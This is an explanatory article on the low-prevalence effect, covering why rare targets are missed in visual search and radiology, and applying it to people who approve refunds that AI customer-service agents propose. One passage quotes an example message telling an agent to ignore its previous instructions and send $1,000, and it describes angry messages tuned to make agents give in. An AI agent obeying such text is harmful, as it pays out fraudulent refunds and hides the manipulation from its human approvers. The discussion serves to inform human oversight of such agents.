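# The low-prevalence effect and missed bad requests in approval queues

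## Approval queues in which few requests are bad

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency of people to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A target is whatever the person is looking for, such as a particular letter in a laboratory display, a knife in a suitcase or a tumour on a mammogram. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a target. The evidence comes from laboratory visual search, airport baggage screening and radiology. In some experiments, the share of targets that people missed was several times higher when targets were rare than when they were common.

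Companies now use AI agents to deal with customers. These agents are programs built on large language models that can look up records and take actions as well as write text. Some companies require a person to approve certain actions before they take effect. The proposed actions form an approval queue, and the person who decides on them is the approver. If the actions are refunds, most requests are honest, so the approver spends the day looking for the few that are not. No published experiment appears to have measured the low-prevalence effect in refund approvers. We can only infer from other tasks whether it affects them, and much depends on the details of the work.

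### From claim to payment

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chat service that an $80 lamp arrived broken, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. The service's AI agent finds the order, compares the claim with the shop's refund policy and proposes to pay $80 to the customer's card. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of suitable work for an agent, because it calls for judgement and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The guide also lists "authorizing large refunds" among the high-risk actions that should trigger human oversight until the company has more confidence in the agent. In a sample refund agent from the software company DBOS, if an order costs more than a set amount, the program emails an administrator, who approves or rejects the refund.

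The amount of information approvers see varies and can be very small. Two pages of developer documentation describe simple approval steps. n8n's *Human-in-the-loop for tools* covers a workflow-automation product in which the agent pauses until a person either approves the action, which then runs with the inputs the AI specified, or denies it, which cancels it. Novu's *Tool approval* describes a similar card with two buttons and gives issuing a refund as an example of when to use it. Macha, which sells an agent for online shops, tried its own card on a test order. The card included a warning that refunds are irreversible, but it identified the order by an internal number instead of the one the customer had used, and the company advises people to open the details before confirming. Macha's card also appears only in chat. When a support ticket starts the agent with nobody in the conversation,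 the refund goes through without approval if the agent's instructions allow it.

An approver who opens the details can see the customer's account of the problem, the order history, the agent's proposal and perhaps a photograph, but can't inspect the lamp itself. The approver can approve the refund, refuse it or, where the company's procedure allows, escalate it to a colleague with more time or authority.

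Wrongly approved refunds may be discovered late or never, whereas a customer who is wrongly refused has a reason to write back. When the customer has to return the item, warehouse staff can eventually inspect it, but Retail Times' *Retailers lose £29 million to returns fraud across 1 million orders* (2026) reports that retailers frequently pay before that inspection and keep the relevant data in separate systems. When the customer keeps or discards the item, there is nothing to inspect. Financial Express recounts a story that went viral in India, in which a customer of the grocery service Swiggy Instamart received a tray with one cracked egg, used an AI image editor to make the whole tray look broken, and got a full refund from customer support without further checks. Had the story not spread, the refund would presumably have stayed in the records as an ordinary one.

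### What makes a request bad

A bad request is one the shop should refuse because the claim is false, the request breaks the shop's policy, or the customer manipulated the agent to get it.

False claims seem to be the most common of these. In a survey of 200 retail decision-makers commissioned by the returns-software company Loop in May and June 2026, 62% named false reports of damaged or missing products among the most common frauds they meet, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Return policies are increasingly deciding where Americans shop online*. Image generators have made the supporting evidence easy to fake. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* documents a case in which a shopper told the bedding company Boll & Branch that a set of sheets had arrived torn, and sent photographs. The fake was crude, and one image still carried an AI watermark. Scott Tannen,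 the chief executive, knew a great deal about cotton and noticed that the rip did not look like frayed cotton. His staff asked the shopper to show the damage on a video call and heard nothing more. When the company went back through recent tickets, it found a handful of other images that also looked artificial.

Policy abuse differs in that everything the customer says can be true. The usual example is wardrobing, in which someone buys a dress, wears it once and returns it for a full refund. The *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025), a report by the National Retail Federation, the American retail trade association, and Happy Returns, a returns processor owned by UPS, distinguishes this from bracketing, which is ordering several sizes and sending most of them back. Bracketing costs retailers money, but it is normal behaviour within the shop's rules, so a request that results from it is not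 bad. An approver therefore needs to know the policy as well as the facts, and the decisive evidence of wardrobing, such as a worn hem or a trace of perfume, may not appear in the queue.

An attacker can manipulate the agent before its request reaches the approver. OpenAI's guide gives the invented example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send $1,000 to the writer's account. Automatic filters can catch a message that blunt, and the guide describes several layers of them. Subtler pressure is harder to filter. J. Bennett of Signifyd, a company that sells fraud prevention, told Modern Retail that fraudsters have worked out what makes customer service give in and use language models to produce waves of angry, carefully tuned messages. If an agent gives in and then writes a tidy proposal, the request may look to the approver like all the others, unless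 the card also shows the conversation behind it.

### How common bad requests are

No one appears to have published the prevalence of bad requests in an AI agent's approval queue. Estimates for retail returns in general range from roughly one in a thousand to one in seven, and most come from companies that sell remedies for return fraud.

The highest figure comes from Appriss Retail, whose software helps retailers reduce returns and stock losses. In a February 2026 release, the company estimated that American shoppers returned $706 billion of merchandise in 2025 and attributed 14.2% of that value, about $100 billion, to fraud and abuse. It analysed returns across 250 million customer identifiers, a far better basis than opinion. But abuse makes up 12 of the 14 percentage points and fraud only about 2. In *Study*, a trade-press summary, Russell (2026) defines abuse as "excessive but legitimate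 returns" and fraud as covering such things as fake receipts and stolen goods. Excessive returns cost the shop money, but an approver who grants one makes no mistake unless the shop's policy forbids it. More than half of the value also came from goods bought and returned in stores, where an online agent is unlikely to be involved.

In the British trade press, InternetRetailing's *Around 2.2% of returns in 2025 have been fraudulent* (2025) cites research by ReBound Returns, which manages returns for retailers. Its figure of about 2.2% is close to Appriss Retail's fraud component. ReBound's later analysis, which Retail Times covered, found £29 million of "potentially fraudulent" returns in a million returned orders. The two findings are hard to reconcile, because if 2.2% of those orders were fraudulent, they would have to average about £1,300 each, which is a lot for a business that handles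 clothes and shoes. Either a few very expensive items dominate the total or "potentially fraudulent" covers many more returns than the 2.2% did.

The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns put the share of returns that are fraudulent at 9%, leaving out wardrobing and bracketing. They surveyed 358 e-commerce professionals at large American merchants and averaged the rough estimates from merchants that track such incidents. Happy Returns told Reuters that its own fraud-detection tool flags less than 1% of returns and that staff confirm about 10% of those as fraud (*UPS company deploys AI to spot fakes amid surge in holiday returns*, Denver Gazette, 2025). Its chief executive gave figures of 1% and 13.5% in CBS News' *How retailers are using AI to stop return fraud*. Both pairs of figures imply about one confirmed fraud per thousand returns, some seventy to ninety times fewer than the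 survey suggests.

Part of that gap is fraud caught earlier. Happy Returns says that its drop-off counters catch most fraud before anything reaches the warehouse, according to Boston 25 News' *Return fraud could be raising the prices you pay*. The warehouse auditors open only the packages that the tool has flagged, so the confirmed figure is a minimum that excludes any fraud the tool misses. The survey figure could be too high or too low, and nothing published establishes where the true figure lies between the two.

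These numbers are also hard to apply to a queue because Appriss Retail measured shares of value, while prevalence is a share of requests. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are bad, and the bad ones average $200 while the others average $50. The bad requests then make up 2% of the queue but about 7.5% of the money. If fraudsters instead keep their claims smaller than average to stay under an approval limit, bad requests make up a smaller share of the money than of the queue. Prevalence also depends on which requests the company sends to the queue. A queue that receives every refund will have a prevalence near that of refunds generally, while one that receives only flagged cases might have 10% or more, as the queue for Happy Returns' auditors does.

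The running example is a queue of 1,000 requests a day, of which 20, or 2%, are bad. This rate is an assumption. It is close to ReBound's estimate and to the fraud component of Appriss Retail's, and it is low enough that the rarity of bad requests might matter. The rate in a real queue could easily be several times higher or lower.

### The four outcomes of a decision

Each request is either bad or legitimate, and the approver either lets it through or stops it. An escalation counts as a stop.

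| | Approver approves | Approver refuses or escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **Bad request** | Miss | Catch |
| **Legitimate request** | Correct approval | False alarm |

The miss rate is the share of bad requests that the approver lets through. If 6 of the 20 bad requests get through, the miss rate is 30%, whatever happens to the other 980 requests. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate requests that the approver stops. Even a low false-alarm rate affects many honest customers. At 5%, the approver stops 49 legitimate requests along with 14 bad ones, so fewer than a quarter of the stopped requests are bad.

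Overall accuracy is close to useless in a queue where few requests are bad. If 20 out of 1,000 requests are bad, an approver who approves all 1,000 without reading them would be 98% accurate while missing every bad request.

How many misses and false alarms an approver makes depends on sensitivity and the decision threshold. Sensitivity, which researchers write as d′ ("d-prime"), is how well the approver can tell bad requests from legitimate ones, regardless of any leaning towards either answer. Relevant knowledge, such as how cotton tears, raises it. The decision threshold is how much evidence the approver needs before calling a request bad. Suppose one approver catches 10 of the 20 bad requests and wrongly stops 20 of the 980 legitimate ones. A stricter colleague, who acts on weaker evidence, catches 16 and wrongly stops about 112. Which of them looks more skilled depends on whether one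 counts catches or complaints about wrongly stopped requests. On the textbook assumption that suspicion follows the same bell-shaped curve for both kinds of request, but shifted upwards for bad ones, the two approvers have the same sensitivity and differ only in threshold. Better evidence or training might help an approver who cannot tell bad requests from legitimate ones, but an approver who can tell them apart and wants more proof needs a different remedy.

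The number of missed bad requests can fall even as the miss rate rises. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 daily requests are bad and approvers miss 10% of them, or 20 a day. The company then installs a filter that removes most bad requests before they reach a person. Only 20 bad requests a day now reach approvers, who miss 30% of them, or 6 a day. (Both miss rates are invented for the arithmetic.) Losses fall by 70% if the average claim is unchanged, but each bad request that reaches an approver is now three times as likely to be approved.

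Financial losses depend on the number of bad requests missed, but someone deciding whether to try again cares about the proportion that get through. The National Retail Federation (2026) reports that organised networks accounted for nearly one in five fraudulent orders in Happy Returns' internal data for 2026, and it describes methods that groups share and repeat. A network that finds a type of claim that gets past both the filter and the approver can send more of the same, so the number of misses may not stay low.

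The miss rate can rise after a filter is installed even if rarity has not made approvers worse at spotting bad requests. Filters tend to remove the easy cases, such as watermarked photographs and blunt commands to the agent, and the remaining bad requests would be harder to catch at any prevalence. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experimenter has to keep the bad requests equally difficult to spot and change only how often they appear.

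## How much more often rare targets are missed

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, varied only how often a target appeared. Volunteers looked at computer displays of overlapping, semi-transparent grey photographs of objects on a background of visual noise, rather like a crude X-ray of a suitcase, and decided whether one of the objects was a tool. When half of the displays contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only one display in a hundred did, they missed 30%. False alarms were negligible.

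When tools were rare, the volunteers also took much less time to decide that a display contained no tool. Wolfe and his co-authors proposed that a long run of correct "no tool" answers leads people to end each search sooner, often before they have looked long enough to find a tool. Older experiments on vigilance had also found that people miss rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that those signals appeared only briefly, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss one. Visual search is a closer comparison to refund approval because the picture stays until the person answers, as a refund request stays on the screen until the approver decides.

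In 2007 Wolfe and five colleagues repeated the experiment with realistic X-ray images of baggage. Volunteers missed 20% of the targets at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2% prevalence. The miss rate a little more than doubled, compared with a roughly fourfold increase in the first experiment, but the rise in percentage points was slightly larger (26 against 23). The ratio depends heavily on how easy the search is, because a low miss rate at 50% prevalence has more room to multiply. It would be unwise to assume that misses would also quadruple in refund reviews.

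*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists experiments that also found the effect in searches for letters, driving hazards, moving objects and skin lesions.

### Screeners, cytologists and radiologists

Most of these volunteers had no training in the task, and missing a target harmed nobody. Professionals know what they are looking for and have reason to care, so they might do better.

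In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) asked newly trained security officers to search five sets of bags. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, banned objects were common in the fourth set and rare in the others. The officers were better at finding the objects in the fourth set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth. That fits a prevalence effect, but the officers had also practised on three sets before the fourth, and the benefits of practice would carry over too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from prevalence alone.

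In 2011, Evans and four colleagues tested cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cervical cancer. The cytologists judged photographs of cells, of which either 50% or a small share (2% or 5%) were abnormal. A group in Boston rated each photograph on a four-point scale and missed 17% of the abnormal ones at the higher prevalence and 30% at the lower. A group in South Wales, who also had to mark where the abnormality was, missed 27% and 42%. The two groups saw different photographs, so their miss rates can't be compared with each other. In both groups, experts working in their own field had a miss rate more than one and a half times as high when abnormalities were rare.

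Participants in both of those studies knew they were being tested. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured misses during ordinary work. They slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal screening work of a large hospital in Boston, giving each case a fictitious name and history. Radiologists had found some of the cancers at screening, and biopsies had confirmed them. The others were in earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found one or two years later. Radiologists had originally called those mammograms normal, but the cancer was visible in hindsight. The researchers spread the cases over nine months, so that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

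The planted cases were divided among fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience, with each case going to one radiologist. None reported recognising a case as planted while reading it, though the system revealed that a case was a test if a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. Nine months after the last case, six of the fourteen read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half of the cases had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, compared with 30% (15 out of 50) when the same cancers were read in the clinic. The false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, but that difference was not statistically significant.

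Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six laboratory readers. The laboratory had an advantage, since six people had a chance to find each cancer there and only one had a chance in the clinic. But all six readers found the same 7 of the 15, so those cancers were evidently visible to a radiologist who was expecting to see cancer.

The study's weakness is that the setting changed along with the prevalence. Evans and her colleagues had little choice, because radiologists would notice if half of the mammograms in a clinic showed cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% would need thousands of normal cases. They argue that radiologists should if anything be more motivated when they believe the patient is real. That is a good answer to the suggestion that the radiologists were careless in the clinic, but it doesn't address the consequences of false alarms. A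 radiologist who calls a mammogram abnormal in the clinic sends a woman for further tests, while the same call in the laboratory has no consequences. People will presumably raise more false alarms and miss less when false alarms have no consequences, whatever the prevalence.

The size of the fall in false alarms also suggests that caution does not fully explain the extra misses. On the earlier bell-curve assumption, the laboratory results correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. If the radiologists had kept that sensitivity in the clinic and simply demanded more evidence, false alarms would have fallen to about 10% as misses rose to 30%. False alarms fell only to 20%, which puts d′ in the clinic at about 1.4. This is a rough calculation from averages, and 20% of 50 normal cases is only ten cases, so the discrepancy may be chance. It may also mean that radiologists were somewhat worse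 at telling cancers from normal tissue during a working day than in a dedicated session, which would not be an effect of rarity.

Even so, the mammography study is the closest of these to an approval queue. Its participants were doing their own jobs at their own pace and did not know which cases were tests, and both kinds of error had real consequences.

### Why some studies of radiologists found nothing

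Before these studies of professionals, Gur and colleagues (2003) ran a large laboratory study of prevalence with 14 readers of medical images and found no significant effect on their accuracy. The researchers' choice of measure explains most of the apparent conflict with the later results.

Gur's team compared areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) rather than miss rates. Readers rate how confident they are that each image is abnormal, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image has a higher rating than a randomly chosen normal one. A reader who guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.

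The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose an approver rates how suspicious each refund request is, from 0 to 100, and refuses anything above 60. A bad request gets 70 and a legitimate one gets 40, so the approver refuses the bad one and approves the other. After weeks of honest requests, the approver rates everything 15 points lower, so the same two requests get 55 and 25. The bad request still ranks above the legitimate one, so the AUC is unchanged, but the approver now approves both. A study that reported only the AUC would find no effect of prevalence, even though the shop would be losing money on bad refunds.

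Something similar may have happened in Gur's data. In *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007) re-examined the confidence ratings from a 14-reader study and found that they varied with prevalence. Evans and colleagues consider this consistent with a shift in the decision threshold. If they are right, the readers could rank the images equally well at every prevalence, but the point at which they would have called an image abnormal changed.

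In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal, and varied only what they told the radiologists about how many abnormal cases to expect. They found no evidence that these expectations affected the radiologists' skill, as Health Imaging's *Radiology* reported. This study also relied on the receiver operating characteristic, so it has the same limitation. And since half of the images were abnormal, none of the radiologists read a long run of normal ones. The result is therefore more relevant to an approver whose manager has just said that fraud is rare than to one who has spent a month approving honest claims.

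### Misses that people can take back

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), accepted that people miss more targets when targets are rare but disputed the reason. They suspected that people often see the target a fraction of a second too late. After dozens of displays without a target, they have already started to press the "absent" key by the time they recognise one. If so, these misses come from hasty key presses rather than failures of perception or judgement.

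They tested this on 20 young adults, who searched for a tool among 3 to 18 objects. Tools appeared on 50% of displays in one block of trials, 10% in another and 2% in a third. Half of the volunteers could press the escape key during the next display to reverse the answer they had just given, and the other half could not change their answers. The table gives the share of tools that each group missed.

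| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No correction possible** | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| **Correction possible: first answers** | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| **Correction possible: final answers** | 4% | 10% | 10% |

The two groups performed similarly on their first answers. The escape key then removed almost two-thirds of the misses at 2% prevalence. Misses made up 94% of all corrections, and volunteers made these corrections without being told they had made a mistake. The group without the key also got no feedback, but it seems to have noticed some of its errors too, since those volunteers slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare tool.

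In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as tools became rarer, even when people could correct their answers. The difference was not statistically significant, and Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct themselves. Their data do not quite support that, because an experiment that small could easily fail to detect a real effect. The group had only ten people, and each of them saw just 20 tools in the 2% block. The experiment does show that a good part of the rise in misses in that task came from answers people knew were wrong almost as soon as they gave them.

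The task was also easy. The objects did not overlap and lay on a plain white background, and answers took less than three seconds on average. Anyone who looked straight at the hammer would recognise it. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with a search much like the earlier one through X-ray images of baggage, where objects overlap and a weapon may be hard to recognise even when someone looks straight at it. They also let people correct their answers, and people still often missed rare targets. Correcting an answer is only possible for someone who has noticed a mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a later experimental paper on cancer screening, therefore treats hasty responses as the explanation only in some circumstances.

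Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that hasty responses could explain many of the misses in radiology. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day, whereas airport screeners inspect a bag in 3 to 5 seconds. They thought Gur's null result indicated that slow, careful work avoids the prevalence effect, and suggested that the high miss rates in radiology had other causes. The mammography study, published six years later, suggests otherwise. Radiologists who were free to take their time missed two and a half times as many cancers in the clinic as in the laboratory, and a slip of the finger is unlikely to explain a normal report on a patient.

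Which of these an approval queue resembles depends on the button and the request. No one seems to have run the comparison with refunds, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. On the simplest approval cards, such as those that n8n and Novu describe, the action goes ahead as soon as the person approves it. An approver who works quickly through such cards is like the volunteers without the escape key. Suppose a photograph of torn sheets has a visible AI watermark, and the approver notices the watermark just as they click. If the company holds each payment for a few minutes and offers an undo button, the approver can still stop the refund. An approver might even do better than the volunteers, who had to correct themselves from memory after the display had gone, because the approver could reopen the request and look again.

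An undo button would do much less for a request that looked fine. The customer with the cracked egg sent a picture that convinced the support staff, and there is no reason to think the staff regretted the refund a second later. The same is true of a dress whose worn hem is not in the photograph, or a manipulated agent whose conversation the card does not show. Those requests are closer to Van Wert's cluttered suitcases, so a company that adds an undo button should expect to recover slips and little else. The share of an approver's misses that are slips is unknown, but it is probably larger where approvers spend three seconds on a card than where they spend a minute.

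### What the experiments add up to

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, conducted a meta-analysis of published visual search experiments that tested people at both low prevalence, defined as 1–30%, and medium prevalence, defined as 40–60%. They screened 1,948 articles and found 62 usable comparisons from 29 publications. For each comparison, they calculated how much the decision threshold and sensitivity differed between the two conditions.

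The meta-analysis reported differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. This puts experiments with different tasks on a common scale. The pooled result for the decision threshold was g = −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare. A shift of 1.8 standard deviations is very large for a psychology finding. If thresholds follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets is stricter than about 96% of people searching for common ones.

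The pooled effect on sensitivity was g = 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, which includes zero. On average, rarity did not make people reliably worse at telling targets from harmless items. An earlier meta-analysis of 37 comparisons from 13 publications (Horowitz, 2017) reached the same conclusion.

In the uncorrected group in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses rose from 10% to 31% and false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools went from 50% to 2% of displays. The rates at 50% and at 2% both give a d′ of about 3.7. Such close agreement is partly luck, because the calculation uses group averages and the 0.06% amounts to about six false alarms in nearly 10,000 displays. Someone who presses "absent" out of habit also makes more misses and fewer false alarms, so a measured shift of the threshold may include some hasty key presses along with a real change in how much evidence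 people require.

The pooled figure averages over wide differences between tasks. Caruso and colleagues estimate that the threshold shift in a new study would fall between −3.50 and −0.10. They stress that the whole range is negative, so rarity should make people stricter in almost any search task. But the effect could be enormous or too small to matter, and the range doesn't show where refund approval would fall. The range for sensitivity is −0.66 to 0.92, so in some tasks people may still get worse at telling targets from non-targets.

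The estimate of −1.80 may be too large. Smaller and less precise studies tended to report bigger shifts, and a statistical test confirmed the pattern (p = 0.013). This pattern would appear if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the small studies used different tasks, and they argue that a few missing null results could hardly cancel an effect of this size. They seem right that the effect exists, but missing results could still have inflated the estimate. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria came with enough data to use. The shift was also larger when experimenters told people after every decision whether they had been right, which approvers seldom learn.

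The shifts did not differ reliably between professionals and novices, or between medical images and simulated baggage. However, the 29 publications include neither the mammography study nor the one on airport screeners, so the pooled estimate leaves out the experiment that came closest to ordinary work.

Most of the low-prevalence conditions lie between 2% and 5%, which is encouraging for refunds because the running example assumes 2%. Few experiments tested prevalence below 1%, where the problem may be worse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted only 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the true rate of bad requests is closer to the one in a thousand implied by Happy Returns' confirmed cases, there is much less evidence to go on.

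Nearly all of these experiments compared rare targets with a condition in which about half of the displays contained one, but no shop has a queue in which half of the refund requests are bad. A company is more likely to want to know what happens when a new filter cuts the share of bad requests from 10% to 2%. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each extra percentage point between the two conditions. By that estimate, people at 2% prevalence would be stricter than people at 10% by about 0.4 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of the headline figure. That can still mean many extra misses. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, the volunteers who could not correct their answers missed 19% of tools at 10% prevalence and 31% at 2%.

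## The decision threshold: how much evidence it takes to refuse

Sensitivity and the decision threshold both come from signal detection theory, which also gives the threshold an approver should use. Even an ideal approver using that threshold would miss a larger share of bad requests as they became rarer, so the low-prevalence effect may not be an error.

### Two curves and one cut-off

Suppose we score how suspicious an approver is after reading a refund request. Legitimate requests average 0 and bad ones average 2, and the scores for each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so this approver has a d′ of 2.

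The curves overlap, so an honest customer whose lamp arrived broken may score 2.5 because of a blurred photograph and two earlier claims, while a fraudster with a convincing picture may score 0.5. The approver can only choose a point on the scale and stop every request above it. With the cut-off at 1, halfway between the averages, the approver misses 16% of bad requests and stops 16% of legitimate ones. Moving it up to 2 reduces false alarms to about 2% but raises the miss rate to 50%. Moving it down to 0 reverses those two figures.

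Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, explain how to calculate d′ from a person's decisions. The formula is d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. An approver who catches 84% of bad requests and stops 16% of legitimate ones has z-values of about 1 and −1, so d′ is about 2. The formula needs both rates, so a company that records only its approvers' misses can't tell a high threshold from poor sensitivity.

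### Where the cut-off should go

Consider a request that falls exactly on the cut-off. If the cut-off is in the best place, approving this request and stopping it have the same expected cost, since otherwise the approver could do better by moving the cut-off. The expected cost of approving is the chance that the request is bad multiplied by the cost of a miss. The expected cost of stopping is the chance that it is legitimate multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. For two bell curves of equal width, these balance at

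x = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

x is the cut-off, p is the prevalence and ln is the natural logarithm. Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same request. The first term, d′/2, is the midpoint between the curves. The second term raises the cut-off when legitimate requests are common or the cost of a false alarm is high, and lowers it when the cost of a miss is high. Locke and Robinson give the same rule but measure from the midpoint, so their version has only the second term.

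With a d′ of 2, the formula gives these results:

| Prevalence and costs | Best cut-off | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%, equal costs** | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| **2%, equal costs** | 2.95 | 83% | 0.2% |
| **2%, a miss ten times as costly** | 1.79 | 42% | 3.6% |

When both kinds of mistake count equally, the best approver for the queue of 1,000 requests with 20 bad ones lets about 17 bad requests through and stops about 2 honest customers. An approver who kept the cut-off at 1 would miss only 3 bad requests but stop about 155 honest customers, making more than eight times as many mistakes overall.

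Approving everything unread would produce 20 mistakes, barely more than the best approver's 18. If the two errors were equally harmful, review would hardly be worth paying for. A company that pays for it presumably thinks that misses do more harm than wrongful refusals.

If a miss does ten units of harm and a false alarm does one, the best approver lets about 8 bad requests through each day and questions roughly 36 honest customers, for a total of about 119 units. The total would be 187 with the cut-off left at 1, and 167 with the cut-off at 2.95. The approver should therefore demand more evidence than at 50% prevalence, but much less than if both errors were equally harmful.

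Better evidence reduces both kinds of error, which moving the cut-off can't do. If a clearer photograph or the full conversation with the agent raised d′ from 2 to 3, the best approver would miss about 3 of the 20 bad requests instead of 8, and would question about 21 honest customers instead of 36.

### Whether the shift is a mistake

Koch and Perona (2009), in *Homo economicus in visual search*, argue that the shift is rational. They asked people to find a familiar target in cluttered scenes, and varied how often it appeared and what people gained or lost by detecting or missing it. People were less likely to detect a target when targets were rare, but larger rewards for detection restored their performance. A model in which people maximise their expected reward predicted detection at every combination of frequency and payment.

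The model fits only when it accounts for how people perceive rewards, and their perception may not be proportional to the money. People in the experiment chose well given what the rewards were worth to them. An approver could do the same and still cost the company a lot of money by treating a $400 loss as only slightly worse than an $80 one.

Refund size should strongly affect the threshold. Suppose that questioning an honest customer costs the shop $8 in staff time and goodwill, and that a miss costs the amount of the refund. If prevalence is 2% and d′ is 2 for claims of every size, an approver using the best cut-off for each size misses 83% of bad $8 claims, 42% of bad $80 claims and 16% of bad $400 claims. For the $400 claims, the high cost of a miss almost exactly offsets the rarity of bad requests, so the best cut-off returns to about 1. An approver who uses one threshold for the whole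 queue therefore questions too many small claims, approves too many large ones, or both.

An approver could also end up with a high threshold without considering how bad each kind of mistake is. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, point out that when targets are rare, a mistake is more likely to be a false alarm. In the example with the cut-off left at 1, false alarms account for about 155 of the 159 mistakes. Lyu and her co-authors suggest that people who learn this will report targets less often. If an approver raised the cut-off until the two kinds of mistake were equally common, it would settle at about 2.25, with 12 misses and 12 false alarms a day. The approver would then miss 60% of bad requests, well above the 42% that is best when a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

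### Speed targets and complaints

Even an approver who weighs consequences perfectly may be weighing different consequences from those the company faces. The figures in the next two paragraphs are invented, since no one seems to have measured what approvers gain or lose from each decision.

Suppose an approver agrees with the company that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but also has a target for requests handled per hour. Approving takes one click, while stopping a request means writing a reason and perhaps answering the customer. Suppose this extra effort counts as 4 units, where a false alarm is a loss of 1 to the company and a miss is a loss of 10. For the approver, stopping a legitimate request is then a loss of 5 units, and stopping a bad one is a gain of 6, because it prevents a loss of 10 but takes 4 units of effort. A miss is now only 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm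 for the approver, instead of 10 times. The approver's best cut-off rises from 1.79 to about 2.85, and 16 of the 20 bad requests get through instead of 8. If the effort of stopping a request counted as more than 10 units, the approver would do best to approve everything.

Complaints also lead approvers to require more evidence before refusing, because only a wrongly refused customer has a reason to complain. If a false alarm is twice as bad for the approver as a miss, the approver lets through about 18 of the 20 bad requests. The approver refuses an honest customer only about once every two days, so a manager who looked only at complaints would think this approver was excellent.

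There is little direct evidence that hurrying people raises their threshold. Caruso and colleagues expected rarity to have a larger effect under short time limits, but found no reliable difference between experiments with and without them. They note that the experiments with tight limits often had simpler displays, which could have hidden an effect. A limit on viewing time also differs from a productivity target because it applies whichever answer a person gives, while the target penalises an approver mainly for stopping requests. The argument about speed targets therefore rests on incentives. An experiment on refund approvers could test it by making refusals as quick as approvals.

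### How far people really move

People usually move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. Locke and Robinson report that this is common in healthy volunteers. Researchers call this conservatism, which is confusing because papers on prevalence use "conservative" for a person who demands a lot of evidence before saying "yes".

*Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared how people respond to frequency and to rewards. The researchers recruited 319 people to look at two squares for 0.3 seconds and judge which contained more dots. In some blocks, participants read on certain trials that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, they read that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one. Both messages make β equal to 3, so the ideal shift is the same for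 a given sensitivity.

The median shift was 70–79% of the ideal distance in response to likelihood, but only 28–41% in response to points. The likelihood figure is calculated as if the message were accurate, but the favoured side was actually correct 66% of the time, or odds of about two to one. By those odds, participants moved slightly too far. They probably relied on what they had read, though, because they had no feedback after each trial and their thresholds were the same in both halves of the experiment. The points were exactly as described, so this problem does not affect the finding that participants responded weakly to them.

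Locke and Robinson found a similarly weak response when they reanalysed an experiment by Aylward, Hales and colleagues, in which people earned four times as much for correctly identifying a high tone as a low one. The ideal threshold was 0.4 from the midpoint, but volunteers without anxiety or low mood set theirs only 0.13 from it, about a third of the ideal distance.

*Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998) is closer to office work than studies of dots and tones, because its participants had to accept or reject items. Ten people examined numbers printed on computer-generated chips while the researchers varied the defect rate and the payoffs. Of the five models tested, the best was one in which people maximise expected utility but move their cut-off less than they should, which the researchers call "sluggish beta".

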